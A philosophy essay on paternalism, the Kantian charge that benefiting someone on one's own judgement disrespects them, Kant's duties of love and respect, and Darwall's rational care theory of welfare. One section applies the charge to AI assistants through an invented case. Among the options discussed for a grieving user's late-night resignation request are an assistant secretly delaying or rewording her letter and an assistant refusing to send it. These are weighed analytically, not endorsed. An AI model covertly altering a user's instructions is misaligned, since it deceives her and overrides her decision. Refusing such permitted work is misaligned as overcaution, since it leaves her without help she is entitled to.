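# Care, relational autonomy and the conflict between respect and welfare

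## How can caring for someone fail to respect them?

Respect and welfare conflict when one person acts for another's good in a way the other did not ask for or does not want. A doctor keeps a bad diagnosis from an anxious patient, or a woman hides her friend's cigarettes. Both mean well and may do some good, but the patient and the smoker have a complaint that the good results don't obviously answer. The complaint, which can be called the "Kantian charge", is that a person who acts for another's good on their own judgement, instead of the other's, fails to respect the other as a person. It owes much to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who put the dignity of rational persons at the centre of ethics.

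Two groups of philosophers have replied that attentive care need not conflict with respect for a person's agency. Care ethicists, among them Nel Noddings, Virginia Held and Eva Kittay, begin moral thinking from relationships in which people look after one another. Theorists of relational autonomy, among them Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, argue that people gain and keep the ability to run their own lives through their dealings with others. Much of the dispute depends on what the terms mean, so definitions come first.

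### Respect, welfare, autonomy and paternalism

To respect someone, in the sense relevant here, is to treat her as having the standing to make claims and to decide about her own life, whatever one thinks of her merits. Stephen Darwall bases a theory of respect on that standing. This kind of respect differs from admiration. I can think my neighbour is foolish with money and still respect her, as long as I treat how she spends it as her decision.

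Welfare is what is good for a person. It differs from what is good overall, because promoting the best candidate may be good overall and still bad for the runner-up. It also differs from what a person chooses, since people sometimes choose jobs that make them miserable.

"Autonomy" means self-government, and it has two senses that are easily confused. Kant's is the autonomy of the will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes a definition of as the will's property of being a law to itself, whatever the things it wills are like. Roughly, people act on maxims, which are personal principles such as "I will lie when it saves trouble", and a will is autonomous when it binds itself by maxims that any rational being could will for everyone. Kant calls a will heteronomous when it lets inclination, emotion or outside authority decide. Personal autonomy,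 the subject of most philosophical work on autonomy since the 1970s, is the capacity to decide for oneself and pursue a course in life, often regardless of its moral content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, most of the recent theories are concerned with whether someone acts for their own reasons, not whether those reasons conform to a moral law.

The difference matters because people who now press the Kantian charge invoke Kant to defend personal autonomy. The choices they want to protect, such as whether to smoke, whom to marry and when to quit a job, mostly spring from the inclinations that Kant left out of autonomy. A Kantian can still connect the two by holding that respect is owed to the capacity for self-government, which people keep even when their choices have nothing to do with the moral law. But that connection needs an argument, which has to come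 in the second step of the charge.

Paternalism is acting against or without someone's will for their own good. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and it is done only because whoever does it believes it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. He finds the first condition the trickiest. A wife who hides her sleeping pills from a possibly suicidal husband acts in a broadly paternalistic way, but it is hard to say which of his liberties she has limited.

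The words "or without" also matter. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, collects five definitions of paternalism from the literature and argues that all of them require the paternalist to go against the other person's will. He then describes Ernest, who is in debt, and his friend Sabina, who secretly pays the debt down. Ernest would be furious if he knew, but it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this. He therefore has no will on the matter for Sabina to oppose, yet she surely still acts paternalistically.

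None of this settles whether paternalism is wrong. Some writers use the word as an accusation, but it is more useful as a description, because we can then ask what, if anything, is wrong with paternalism.

### The charge, step by step

The Kantian charge starts from a passage in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), at 4:429 (volume and page of the standard German edition). Kant there commands us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. The argument then runs:

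1. Persons are ends in themselves. They do not exist for some further purpose, and nobody may treat them merely as tools.
2. Persons set their own ends. They have the capacity to decide what is worth pursuing and to pursue it, and this capacity is what gives them their special status.
3. Whoever acts for a person's good on their own judgement puts that judgement in the place of the person's own.
4. So the act wrongs the person, even when it benefits them.

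Kant states the first step outright, and a few pages later (4:437) he says that setting itself an end distinguishes rational nature from the rest of nature. Later writers have had to do more on the third and fourth steps. The objection in these steps is to help on the helper's terms. It cannot be to helping people as such, since Kant himself lists beneficence among the duties of love.

Dworkin reports the Kantian thought that denying adults their own decisions, however mistaken, treats them "as simply means to their own good". The phrase makes sense if "their own good" is a goal the helper has picked, although using someone normally means using them for somebody else's benefit. A doctor who calms a patient with a comforting lie, for example, manipulates her beliefs to reach a goal he chose for her. Dworkin adds that Kant's ethics rules out lying and force, the main instruments of paternalism,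 even to stop people from harming others. If so, it would hardly allow them to stop people from harming themselves.

Kantian views need not treat this conclusion as absolute, though Dworkin observes that they often do. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, accepts something very like steps 1 to 3 and concludes only that paternalism gives a powerful reason against an act, which a large enough benefit may outweigh. He also thinks the weight of that reason varies with the manner of the interference. Suppose I spend too much. One friend tries to make me thriftier by insisting that I give her nothing for her birthday, while another secretly disables the advertisements on my computer. Both act for my good, but the second interferes more with how I make decisions.

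The argument also faces a fundamental objection. Step 4 assumes that an act can benefit a person and wrong her at once, which treats welfare and respect as separate. Dworkin notes that some people believe being respected as an independent agent is itself part of what is good for a person. If they are right, the patient who hears the lie may not be better off at all, and whether paternalism ever benefits the person it is meant to help is no longer a simple matter of fact. That would shrink the conflict between respect and welfare, but I doubt it would remove it, since a person can lose a little respect and gain ten years of life.

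### Shiffrin's version: one judgement in place of another

The best-known modern statement of step 3 comes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in a 2000 essay on contract law. Courts sometimes decline to enforce a contract because its terms are grossly unfair, and critics call this paternalist. Shiffrin replied that the criticism relies on a misleading account of paternalism. The usual account takes the paternalist's motive to be concern for the other person's welfare. Shiffrin argued that the motive may simply be that the paternalist "knows better than the agent, or may better implement," something that the agent has the authority to do for herself (quoted in Groll). The wrong lies in taking over a decision that belonged to the agent, which Shiffrin calls both an intrusion into her agency and an insult to it.

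Cholbi groups her account with his own and Groll's as "rational will" views. He argues that on all three, paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's because they think that person is less competent in the matter at hand. This belief can be narrow, so a good accountant may be paternalistic about your savings but not about your diet. It need not be conscious or involve seeing anyone as a child.

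This makes step 3 much more precise. It explains why giving someone reasons normally doesn't wrong them, since they still make the decision, and why consent removes the complaint. It also covers omissions. A doctor who withholds a diagnosis leaves her patient's reasoning as it was, but she is relying on that, because she has worked out what he would do if he knew and prefers what he will do without knowing.

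Cholbi thinks that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on them. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that it is objectionable because it expresses that the other person cannot judge well for herself, and that neither coercion nor bad motive is needed to explain the wrong. If Cornell is right, context and manner matter a great deal, and a carer could perhaps avoid the wrong by not sending that message, whereas on Cholbi's view even a tactful intrusion is an insult. Sabina's secret payments seem to me to favour Cholbi, since Cornell would have to say that they express an insult that nobody hears.

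The other disagreement is about how much ordinary kindness the charge condemns. In a later essay, Groll proposed that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or mainly for their own good, unless they authorise others to do so. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, objects that birthday presents are a problem for this view. Amy knows that her co-worker Sam likes reading and buys him a book. She acts for his good without his explicit authorisation, yet she owes him no apology. Groll can answer that we normally presume an implicit welcome. Sheintul thinks it simpler to say that Amy has taken nothing over from Sam. In a second version, Sam has told her that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, but she gives him one anyway because she thinks he is missing out. Here she ignores a decision that was his to make.

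I think Sheintul has the better argument. If acting for someone's good without permission were wrong in itself, care would be suspect from the start. If the wrong lies in taking over, a carer can act for a person's sake all day and do wrong only at particular moments, and we can then ask which ones.

Groll describes a patient, Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands this and refuses. A doctor who operates anyway is a plain paternalist, even if she seriously considered his refusal and found it outweighed. But suppose she weighs his refusal along with everything else and finds that, this time, it tips the balance. She does what he wants because he wants it, yet on Groll's view she may still disrespect him, because she treated his will as one weighty consideration among others when it should have settled the matter. So respect depends on how a person took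 the other's decision into account, as well as on what they did.

### The charge against AI assistants

AI assistants are programs that answer requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks such as sending email. Their developers increasingly want them to look after users' wellbeing as well as follow instructions, understandably, because an assistant that only pleases people can flatter them into bad decisions. But looking after someone's wellbeing requires a view of what is good for them, and the assistant gets that view largely from training that the user neither chose nor saw. When it acts on that view against the user's request, it seems to do just what step 3 describes.

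In some ways, an AI assistant is more open to the charge of disrespect than a friend is. Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, argues that closeness can justify interference that would be wrong from a stranger, because intimates share a history, know each other well and are vulnerable to each other. An assistant may have only a few messages to go on, and it does not stand to lose a friend. Tsai also distinguishes the typical complaint about the state (it limits my choices) from the typical complaint about friends and relatives (you don't trust me). Both complaints can apply to an assistant, because one company's training decisions shape millions of conversations, much as a public policy would, but each user receives the result as a remark addressed to her.

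Shiffrin's account can still apply to an assistant even if, as a defender might say, a program has no judgement to substitute and no opinion of anyone's competence. Its developers do have judgement, and theirs takes the place of the user's. On Cornell's account, what matters is what the act expresses, which does not depend on a motive behind it.

Consider an invented case. It is one in the morning. A woman whose mother died three weeks ago has told her assistant that she is hardly sleeping. Now she asks it to write a letter resigning from her job, with immediate effect, and to send it to her manager from her account. She has not asked for advice. The assistant could do any of these things:

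- Comply. It writes the letter and sends it. It might do so because the decision is hers, or because it estimates that getting her way will do her the most good tonight; with Bob's doctor in mind, those are different acts.
- Comply after voicing its worry once. It says that she may not be able to take the letter back and that she sounds exhausted, and then, if she still wants it sent, sends it.
- Ask questions first. Had she been thinking of leaving before her mother died? Does she want it to go tonight? A good deal depends on whether the answers are for her use or are a test that she has to pass.
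- Quietly delay or soften the letter. It schedules the email for the next afternoon without telling her, or turns the resignation into a request for leave. This is the only option on the list that works by keeping her in the dark.
- Refuse. It tells her openly that it will not send the letter. She can still write and send one herself, so her decision stands and she loses only a convenient means. (Sheintul discusses a man who hides his own car keys to keep a friend from a concert that may ruin her hearing, and she counts that as interference, although the keys are his.)

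Her state complicates the choice. Soft paternalists, in Dworkin's terminology, allow interference only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, one may stop a man from stepping onto a broken bridge if there is no way to warn him, but once he knows the bridge is broken, the choice is his. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even then. The woman knows what a resignation letter does, but one may doubt whether tonight's decision is really hers. Tsai notes that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg counted powerful passions and gripping moods such as depression among the things that make conduct less than voluntary. Grief might belong on that list, but it might also have shown her that she no longer wants the job.

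The reply from care ethics and relational autonomy may either dissolve the conflict or move it. It dissolves the conflict if, once we understand care properly as attention to this woman's own needs and outlook, the caring option is never a disrespectful one. The Kantian charge then applies only to bad care. It moves the conflict if the carer no longer overrules the woman about what is good for her, but somebody still has to judge whether the decision is truly her own, or whether she would welcome the help. If that judgement can go against what she says, the substitution in step 3 still happens, one stage earlier.

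## Does Kant set love and respect against each other?

In the *Groundwork* passage behind the Kantian charge, Kant tells us to treat people as ends but says little about how to help them. He returned to the matter in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In its second part, the *Doctrine of Virtue*, he divided our ethical duties to other people into duties of love and duties of respect, and compared the two to physical forces acting in opposite directions. Kant therefore seems to support the view that caring about someone conflicts with respecting them, but whether he does depends on what he meant by "love" and "respect".

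### Love and respect as maxims

Kant thought that nobody can feel love at will, so a duty to feel it would be absurd (6:401). But people can adopt maxims, and the love he counts as a duty, "practical love", is the maxim of benevolence, which leads a person to do others good (6:449). Respect is also a maxim, that of limiting our self-esteem by the dignity of another person. Someone who follows it does not demand that others think little of themselves beside him, however highly he thinks of himself. Kant also states both duties in terms of ends. Love requires us to make other people's ends our own, as long as they are not immoral, and respect forbids us to degrade anyone to a mere means to our ends (6:450).

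The maxim of benevolence is less clear than it looks. Fahmy (2010), in *Kantian Practical Love*, finds three different accounts in Kant. In the *Groundwork*, practical love is doing good from duty. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, it is carrying out all one's duties to one's neighbour gladly, or at least striving to. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797), Kant defines benevolence as satisfaction in the happiness of others, which sounds like a feeling. Fahmy concludes that the duty in this last work is to change oneself by cultivating a benevolent disposition and the desire to help. If she is right, a man who gives to charity every month as a matter of policy, but never comes to care how anyone fares, has not yet done what Kant asks. Walschots (2023), in *The Rationality of Love*, also argues that Kantian love is not only a feeling. On this reading, all love is either benevolence or complacence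 (roughly, pleasure in someone), and both are rational.

Love and respect affect the recipient differently. We owe people respect, so nobody has to thank us for it. Help is not owed in the same way, and it puts the recipient under an obligation of gratitude (6:450), which Kant thought no repayment could fully discharge (6:455). Help can therefore lower someone in his own eyes even when the helper means well.

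In section 23 Kant claims that the moral law always unites love and respect in one duty. At a given moment one of them is the principle a person acts on, and the other comes with it as an "accessory" (6:448). When someone gives money to a poor man, for example, love is the principle, but respect requires the giver to spare the man humiliation by behaving as if the money were merely his due or a small favour. Treating the money as his due need not be a pretence. A few pages later Kant remarks that the rich mostly owe their means to injustice, and he asks whether their help to the needy deserves to be called beneficence (6:454).

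### The limits on helping

Help also goes wrong when the helper decides what the other person's happiness consists in. Kant rules this out in terms close to the Kantian charge. He writes that I can benefit someone "only in accordance with his concepts of happiness", and that forcing a gift on a person fails to do this. He makes exceptions for young children and the insane (6:454).

Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, connect this limit with Kant's view that nobody has a duty to perfect other people. Kant holds that everyone ought to have two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others, and insists that we cannot swap them round (6:385). A person's perfection consists in setting her own ends by her own concepts of duty, and no one else can do that for her. Baron and Fahmy add that friends can help, but only by helping her to reach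 her own ends. Treating an adult as a good parent treats a child is disrespectful, even when the reasons are wholly unselfish.

A helper does not have to do whatever people ask, though. Other people decide what counts as their happiness, but Kant adds that I may refuse them many things that they think will make them happy and I do not, as long as they have no right to demand them (6:388). He also says that we should not tempt people into acts that their conscience could later trouble them for (6:394). And beneficence is a "wide" duty, so people may judge how and how much to help (6:390). Baron and Fahmy point out that a helper may pick those of someone's ends that she expects to make him happy, although Kant doesn't say she must.

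Kant's advice to rich benefactors seems to conflict with the Kantian charge. He says they should act as though the other person honours them by accepting or, better still, give in complete secrecy (6:453). Sabina paid down Ernest's debt in secret, and Groll still counts her as a paternalist. Secrecy prevents humiliation, since Ernest can't feel beholden to a benefactor he doesn't know about, but it doesn't answer the complaint that his finances were his to run. Her gift also fails Kant's own test at 6:454 if Ernest's idea of a good life includes getting out of debt by himself, as the fury we are told to expect from him suggests. Sparing someone's pride is therefore a separate requirement from leaving him his decisions, and a tactful person can meet the first by violating the second.

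### Attraction and repulsion

In section 24, Kant asks us to think of human beings as members of a moral world that, like the physical world, is held together by attraction and repulsion. Out of mutual love, people should come constantly closer to one another, and out of the respect they owe one another, they should keep their distance. If either force failed, "nothingness (immorality)" would swallow up the whole realm of moral beings, an image Kant borrows from the poet Albrecht von Haller (6:449).

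As a figure of speech, this is vivid but rather vague. Sanchez Borboa (2023), in *Kant and the Balance of Moral Forces*, thinks it contains an argument that Kant had already made about matter. In his *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science*, Kant held that matter fills space only because two forces balance. Matter that only repelled other matter would disperse to infinity, leaving no definite amount of it anywhere, and matter that only attracted would shrink to a single point. Space would be empty in both cases, so matter must have both forces.

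To carry the argument over to persons, Sanchez Borboa needs a moral equivalent of distance, and he finds it in people's ends. Two people are closer the more of each other's ends they have adopted, each for the other's sake. The argument then runs:

1. Imagine people whom duty can move to respect but never to love. They keep out of one another's way and pursue their own interests. They might work together by accident, say when one fire threatens both their houses, but duty could never move them to take up someone else's end because it is that person's end. They disperse.
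2. Imagine people whom duty can move to love but never to respect. Each throws himself into the other's projects, and no thought of duty can stop him from using himself, or a willing third party, as a mere means to them. Nobody keeps any boundaries, and they collapse into one another.
3. Moral relations need people who remain separate agents and also share ends. So human beings can have moral relations only if duty can move them to both love and respect.

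Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a maxim rules out the two failures in different ways. Sanchez Borboa observes that a world without beneficence is conceivable, though no one could rationally will it. A world where people sometimes treat one another as mere means is incoherent, for the same reason that a world of lying promises is.

This argument is better than one might expect from a line of poetry, but its second step is open to challenge. Love in Kant's sense already involves adopting only the other person's permissible ends, and adopting them as that person's, which seems to build in some respect. Sanchez Borboa replies that love of this kind keeps only a minimal distance, whereas respect in the full sense protects the integrity of both people, including the one who loves. That seems right about people who wear themselves out for others, but it has less bearing on paternalism.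 The selfless lover takes up the other person's ends so completely that he has none of his own left, while the paternalist acts on her own view of what is good for the other person. She remains quite separate from that person, who might want less distance between them.

The argument is also about which capacities people must have for any morality to exist between them. Sanchez Borboa distinguishes it from the everyday tension between kindness and respect, and does not try to derive it from cases where the two conflict. The argument does not resolve such cases either.

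Kant uses the comparison again for friendship. He defines perfect friendship as the union of two persons through equal mutual love and respect, in which love draws friends together and respect keeps them at a proper distance (6:469–470). Eleni Filippaki, whose work Sanchez Borboa discusses, holds that the tension between love and respect is the key to friendship and underlies all moral relations, so people constantly struggle to keep their own agency while opening themselves to the ends of others. The virtue ethicist Christine Swanton adopts coming close and keeping one's distance in her own theory, as two basic ways of responding well to people. She has called Kant's remarks on the subject "arguably one of the most profound passages in normative ethical theory".

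### Opposed, joined or the same thing?

In *Kant on the Relation between Duties of Love and Duties of Respect*, Bacin (2013) argues that love and respect push in opposite directions but balance each other. He thinks Kant welcomes this equilibrium, so it is wrong to describe the two as in tension. On Bacin's reading, "distance" means recognising someone as a moral being without yet taking up any of their ends, and has nothing to do with being reserved.

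Part of Bacin's case is historical. Before 1797, German moral philosophers divided duties to others into justice, which belonged to law, and love, which covered the whole of ethics. Christian Wolff derived every duty to others from love. Kant at first followed the same division. The *Groundwork*'s examples of duties to others are making no false promises and being beneficent, and Bacin finds no duties of respect in any of Kant's lectures. They first appear in Kant's preparatory notes for the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Until then, an insult counted as an injury to someone's honour and so as a matter of justice. Kant changed his view when he decided that we have to esteem a person's status as a moral being, whatever their merit.

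In section 23, Kant is connecting a new class of duties with an old one. Bacin holds that the two are independent in content, since you can state either without mentioning the other, and that one law requires both. In the notes, that law is "bear love and respect to everyone". It is fairly easy to see how love depends on respect. Taking up a person's ends makes sense only if you already regard her as someone who sets ends, and gratitude makes sense only between people who can have obligations to each other, a standing that Darwall places at the centre of respect. The link from respect to love is harder to see, and Bacin admits that Kant should have explained it more fully. Bacin suggests that someone who refrains from mocking a colleague because he sees him as a person can't consistently be indifferent to what the colleague is trying to do, and must at least ask himself whether he can help.

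Bacin also claims that disrespect damages what Kant calls a person's "moral well-being". That would give Kant a version of the view Dworkin reported, that being respected is part of a person's good. But Kant's remark at 6:394 is about not leading people into temptation, and it has to be stretched somewhat to cover insults and condescension.

In *Love and Respect in the Doctrine of Virtue* (1998), Marcia Baron doubts that duties of love and duties of respect are as sharply opposed as Kant makes them. Sanchez Borboa reports her conclusion that Kant "takes a good point too far" and exaggerates how much distance we need to keep in order to respect other people's freedom. Benevolence must be respectful to count as benevolence, and without respect love can be "paternalistic or otherwise invasive", but respect hardly needs love, except perhaps to keep it from becoming aloof.

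Sanchez Borboa accepts the asymmetry. He argues that respect requires distance only in the sense of not crossing certain boundaries, which is different from moving further and further away. To show that respect still needs love, he describes someone who gets an attractive academic job while a colleague is still looking for one. Boasting about it would be disrespectful. Saying nothing, so that the colleague hears the news from somebody else, is respectful but cold. The best course is to tell the colleague and make clear how much luck was involved.

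The example seems to support Baron at least as much. The silent colleague is unkind but has still respected his rival, whereas the donor who humiliates a poor man has not been kind to him. Baron's view that love depends on respect, but not the reverse, is enough to address what is wrong with paternalism, because the Kantian objection is to love without respect.

Robert Johnson draws love and respect closer still, arguing that the duties of love derive from the principle of respect for humanity and that we perform them out of respect, so that "love" means only respect as it applies to helping people. The *Groundwork* gives him some support, since Kant says there that if I am to treat someone fully as an end in herself, her ends must as far as possible be mine too (4:430). Fahmy replies that this derivation is missing from the *Doctrine of Virtue*. Johnson also can't easily explain why we owe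 people respect but not love, or why help calls for gratitude when respect does not. These objections seem decisive against his view as a reading of the 1797 text. The underlying idea is harder to dismiss, and Sanchez Borboa himself treats the later duty of love as a more definite version of what the *Groundwork* demands. If Johnson were right, love and respect could never conflict, because love would be a form of respect. But respect itself would still involve the everyday conflict between furthering a person's ends and keeping out of her decisions.

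David Velleman objects to the other half of the comparison. He denies that love is a drive to come closer and describes it as a state of suspended attention, something like wonder or awe. But Velleman is writing about an emotion, while Kant is writing about a maxim. In section 24, coming closer to someone means taking up her ends, which a person can do without wanting her company. Velleman could therefore be right about love as most people know it without contradicting Kant's claim.

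Velleman's second claim bears more directly on care. Merritt explains in *Love, Respect, and Individuals* that Velleman treats respect and love as responses to the same value, the value of a person. On his view, respect is the minimum that this value requires of us, and love is an optional maximum. Merritt argues that love is not optional in the *Doctrine of Virtue*. Someone who is never arrogant and never mocks or defames anybody has avoided vice, but Kant calls that mere lack of virtue (6:464).

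Merritt's example is a person hurrying along a narrow pavement who would rather not give way to a stranger. He reminds himself that the stranger also has somewhere to be, and steps aside. He has done what respect requires, but he saw the stranger only as an obstacle. Merritt thinks a virtuous person's respect would come with a readiness to be glad that the stranger exists. She is answering Robin Dillon, who prefers the ethics of care to Kant's because she thinks Kantian respect is blind to everything about people except their rational nature, and so makes them interchangeable. Merritt's answer depends on love being part of Kantian virtue from the start. So Dillon may be partly right, since respect on its own might well be as blind as she says.

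### When a person's own idea of happiness harms them

Baron, Bacin and Sanchez Borboa disagree about much, but they all hold that help must be respectful to be what Kant means by beneficence. This changes the fourth step of the Kantian charge, that an act can benefit a person and wrong her at once. On Kant's view, forcing a gift on someone does her no good at all.

Much of this harmony arises because Kant's duty of love is to promote people's happiness as they conceive it, which may differ from their welfare. A helper who serves only the ends people already have will seldom clash with their authority over those ends. The difficulty returns when someone's own concept of happiness is bad for them.

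Suppose a retired man has failing lungs, and the best part of his day is smoking with his friends in the evening. His doctor has warned him that smoking will shorten his life, but he prefers a shorter life that includes those evenings. He can no longer walk to the shop, so he asks his daughter to buy his cigarettes. Kant's rules give her some guidance. She may not hide the packet he already has or swap it for a harmless substitute, because she would be benefiting him according to her concept of happiness rather than his. She may refuse to buy the cigarettes, since he has no right to that help. She may also buy them if his end is permissible, and nothing in these passages forbids her from arguing with him first.

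Kant leaves it to the daughter to judge whether to refuse to buy her father's cigarettes. She has to judge whether smoking is good for him, and his own concept of happiness can't help her, since that is what is in doubt. Refusing is also not always as innocent as 6:388 makes it sound. If nobody else can go to the shop, then by refusing she decides the matter for him almost as surely as if she had hidden the packet. Sheintul counts the man who hid his own car keys as interfering too. Kant's proviso about rights covers some of these cases. A patient plausibly has a right to his own diagnosis, so a doctor could not appeal to 6:388 to keep it from him. It is much harder to argue that a father has a right to have his daughter run errands for him.

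The ban on promoting immoral ends complicates things further. Kant held that we have a duty to ourselves to keep our powers of mind and body fit for whatever ends we might have (6:392). If heavy smoking breaches that duty, the daughter may not make her father's end her own, and refusing is required, not just permitted. She would then be judging how well he carries out his duties to himself. She would not be trying to perfect him, which Kant thinks impossible, but her father might not notice the difference.

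Baron and Fahmy note that Kant sometimes defines happiness as the satisfaction of one's inclinations and elsewhere as satisfaction with one's state, so long as one is sure that it will last (6:387). The father wants a cigarette tonight, and he may also want to be at his granddaughter's wedding in three years. On the second definition, his daughter can oppose tonight's request by appealing to his happiness as he himself conceives it. This can be more respectful than overruling him, for instance if he has asked her to remind him of the wedding whenever he weakens. If he hasn't, she is relying on her interpretation of what he wants, against what he says he wants. Kant calls happiness an indeterminate concept (4:418), so a determined helper will usually find such an interpretation.

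Someone must also judge who falls under Kant's exception for young children and the insane. The bereaved woman who wants her resignation sent at one in the morning is neither a child nor insane, so Kant would apparently leave the decision to her. But grief and lack of sleep can cloud a person's judgement for a night without making her insane, and he gives no rule for that.

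## Can a person's good be defined by what those who care for them should want?

When someone's own idea of happiness is bad for her, a helper needs some other account of her good. Stephen Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) defines a person's good as what anyone who cares for her should want for her. To anyone worried by the Kantian charge, this may seem to let the carer settle what is good for the person she looks after. But in his work on respect, Darwall argues that knowing what is good for another person does not give someone the authority to decide for her.

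### The rational care theory

Darwall calls his view the rational care theory of welfare. It comes down to one definition:

*Something is good for a person if and only if one ought to want it for that person's sake, insofar as one cares for them.*

"Ought" here refers, in a very general sense, to what it makes sense for a carer to want, regardless of what carers actually want. A devoted mother who longs for her son to join the family firm may be wrong about what is good for him.

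Wanting something "for that person's sake" takes more than wanting her to do well. Darwall borrows a point from Mill, who thought that people first want money for what it buys and then, by association, come to want it for itself. Someone might come to want another person's welfare in the same way, or on a whim, without caring about her. If she then fell ill, he would be frustrated, as he would be at the failure of any other hope, whereas someone who cared for her would be sad on her behalf.

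The last clause limits the definition to the viewpoint of care. A manager who is fond of one applicant should want him to get the job insofar as she cares for him, even though she ought to hire somebody else.

The definition doesn't settle which things are good for people. Two philosophers could accept it even if one thinks that only pleasure benefits anyone and the other adds friendship and knowledge. Darwall argues separately, in a view he traces to Aristotle, that people benefit most from activities in which they appreciate something of real worth, such as listening closely to a fine piece of music or bringing up a child.

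### Reasons for others and for oneself

Philosophers usually assume that if something is good for me, it follows that I have a reason to pursue it. Darwall's counterexample is a depressed man who would rather sleep than go out with his friends. He agrees that going out would be better for him but can't see why that matters, since he doesn't think he is worth caring for. A man who loathes himself might even treat the benefit as a reason to stay at home. Both men are mistaken, but neither contradicts himself, as he would if "good for me" meant "what I have reason to pursue".

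Darwall concludes that welfare gives people reasons by way of care. He compares this with means and ends. If I adopt an end, consistency requires me to take the necessary means or give up the end. Likewise, if I care for someone, consistency requires me to be guided by her good. So far the reason is conditional on my caring, but it can't rest on the mere fact that I care, because then it would lapse as soon as I stopped. When I care for someone, I take her to be worth caring for, and if she is, her good gives anyone who can help, including her, a reason to do so.

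Philosophers call a reason of this kind "agent-neutral", meaning that it applies to everyone. An "agent-relative" reason, such as my reason to keep my own promise, can't be stated without mentioning the person who has it. Because the reason to help the depressed man is agent-neutral, a stranger has it too, whatever the man thinks of himself. This conclusion also assumes that the man is worth caring for, which few would deny but which doesn't follow from the definition. Critics doubted whether welfare gives agent-neutral reasons, and Darwall returned to the question in his *Reply to Griffin, Raz, and Wolf* (2006).

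The depressed man also illustrates the difference between empathy and sympathy. Empathy, as Darwall uses the word, is imagining oneself into another person's viewpoint and feeling things as he feels them. A friend who empathises with the depressed man will feel how worthless he seems to himself, and perfect empathy might even persuade the friend that there was no point in getting him out of bed. To sympathise with him is to take the viewpoint of someone who cares for him, from which he matters a good deal. Darwall thinks respect depends more on empathy than on sympathy.

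### When values and welfare part

Consider a mother who has spent ten years fighting to make a factory clean up the river beside her children's school. Her heart is failing, and her doctor has told her to stop. The river will take decades to recover, so she will not live to see it clean. She understands all this and carries on.

On Darwall's definition, the mother's good is what her sister, who loves her, ought to want for her sake. The sister should want her to sleep, to live longer and to have the satisfaction of doing something worthwhile, which Darwall counts among the main sources of benefit. Suppose the sister weighs these and correctly concludes that stopping would be better for the mother. The mother could agree and still carry on without being irrational, because she cares more about the river and the children than about herself. Darwall makes a similar point about environmentalists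 who work for results that will come long after their deaths. Even if a clean river could benefit them then, the benefit would hardly be in proportion to how much they cared about it.

If welfare consisted in getting what one most values, the mother's choice would not make her worse off overall. Darwall objects that self-sacrifice would then be impossible, except through weakness of will. Defenders of desire theories, on which a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants, dispute this. Chris Heathwood argues in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) that even the simplest desire theory leaves room for self-sacrifice if it takes the right form. It might, for instance, count desires over a whole life, since getting what she wants most this year could prevent the mother from getting many things she would have wanted later. So the argument from self-sacrifice is probably not decisive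 for Darwall. The depressed man is a harder case for his opponents, because someone can see what would benefit him and be unmoved.

### Why care alone cannot supply respect

The sister knows what would be best for the mother, and the definition gives her a reason to want it. Darwall thinks it does not also give her permission to cancel the mother's meetings behind her back. Care responds to a person's welfare, while respect responds to her dignity, which he thinks limits how others may treat her.

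His example is a child who doesn't want to eat his broccoli. When he is a toddler, his reluctance need not count with his parents in its own right. It matters as a sign that the meal will be frustrating or unpleasant for him, which they can weigh against his health. Once he has grown up, his wishes count in their own right, and parents who still considered only his good would be paternalistic in the bad sense.

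Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, takes the example further. A middle-aged daughter has come home to her parents, who urge her to eat her broccoli although she has protested. They love her and have thought about it carefully. They accept that running her own life is part of an adult's welfare, and they subtract the harm their nagging will do, but they still conclude that she will be better off if she eats it. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but he argues that even if they were right, they would have failed to recognise her authority to demand that they leave such choices to her. He cites Shiffrin in support.

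This also answers the suggestion that respect is simply part of a person's good. Darwall can agree that being respected benefits her. The parents have already counted that benefit, but they still decide how much weight to give it.

Darwall explains what they leave out by comparing two things the daughter might say. She might argue that she would be happier choosing her own meals. If she convinces them, they gain another reason of the kind they were already acting on, a fact about what would be good for her. Or she might tell them to back off, which gives them what he calls a second-personal reason, one that exists only because she has the authority to make a demand of them.

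Darwall developed this idea at length in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If a sergeant validly orders a private to do push-ups, the private has a reason to do them that doesn't depend on any good the exercise will do. A private who refuses not only makes a mistake but also wrongs the sergeant. Likewise, if someone is standing on your foot, your pain gives him one reason to move, and your authority to tell him to get off gives him another. Darwall holds that four ideas imply one another: the authority to make a demand, the demand itself, the reason it creates, and the other person's accountability for complying. He thinks nobody can derive them from facts about benefit. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), he finds the same kind of reason behind rights, moral obligation and the idea of a moral agent.

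The difference matters in practice. Parents who misjudge their daughter's diet have made an error, whereas parents who ignore her demand owe her an apology. Anyone may blame them, but she has a complaint of her own. You also can't justify disrespecting one person by securing more respect overall. Suppose that secretly cancelling your sister's climbing holiday for her own good would shock your brother into dropping his plan to do the same to your cousin. If autonomy were merely something valuable to have more of, the two interferences would be equally bad, and you ought to cancel the holiday if that would protect two cousins from interference. But your sister has a claim against you in particular, and preventing other people's interference doesn't meet it.

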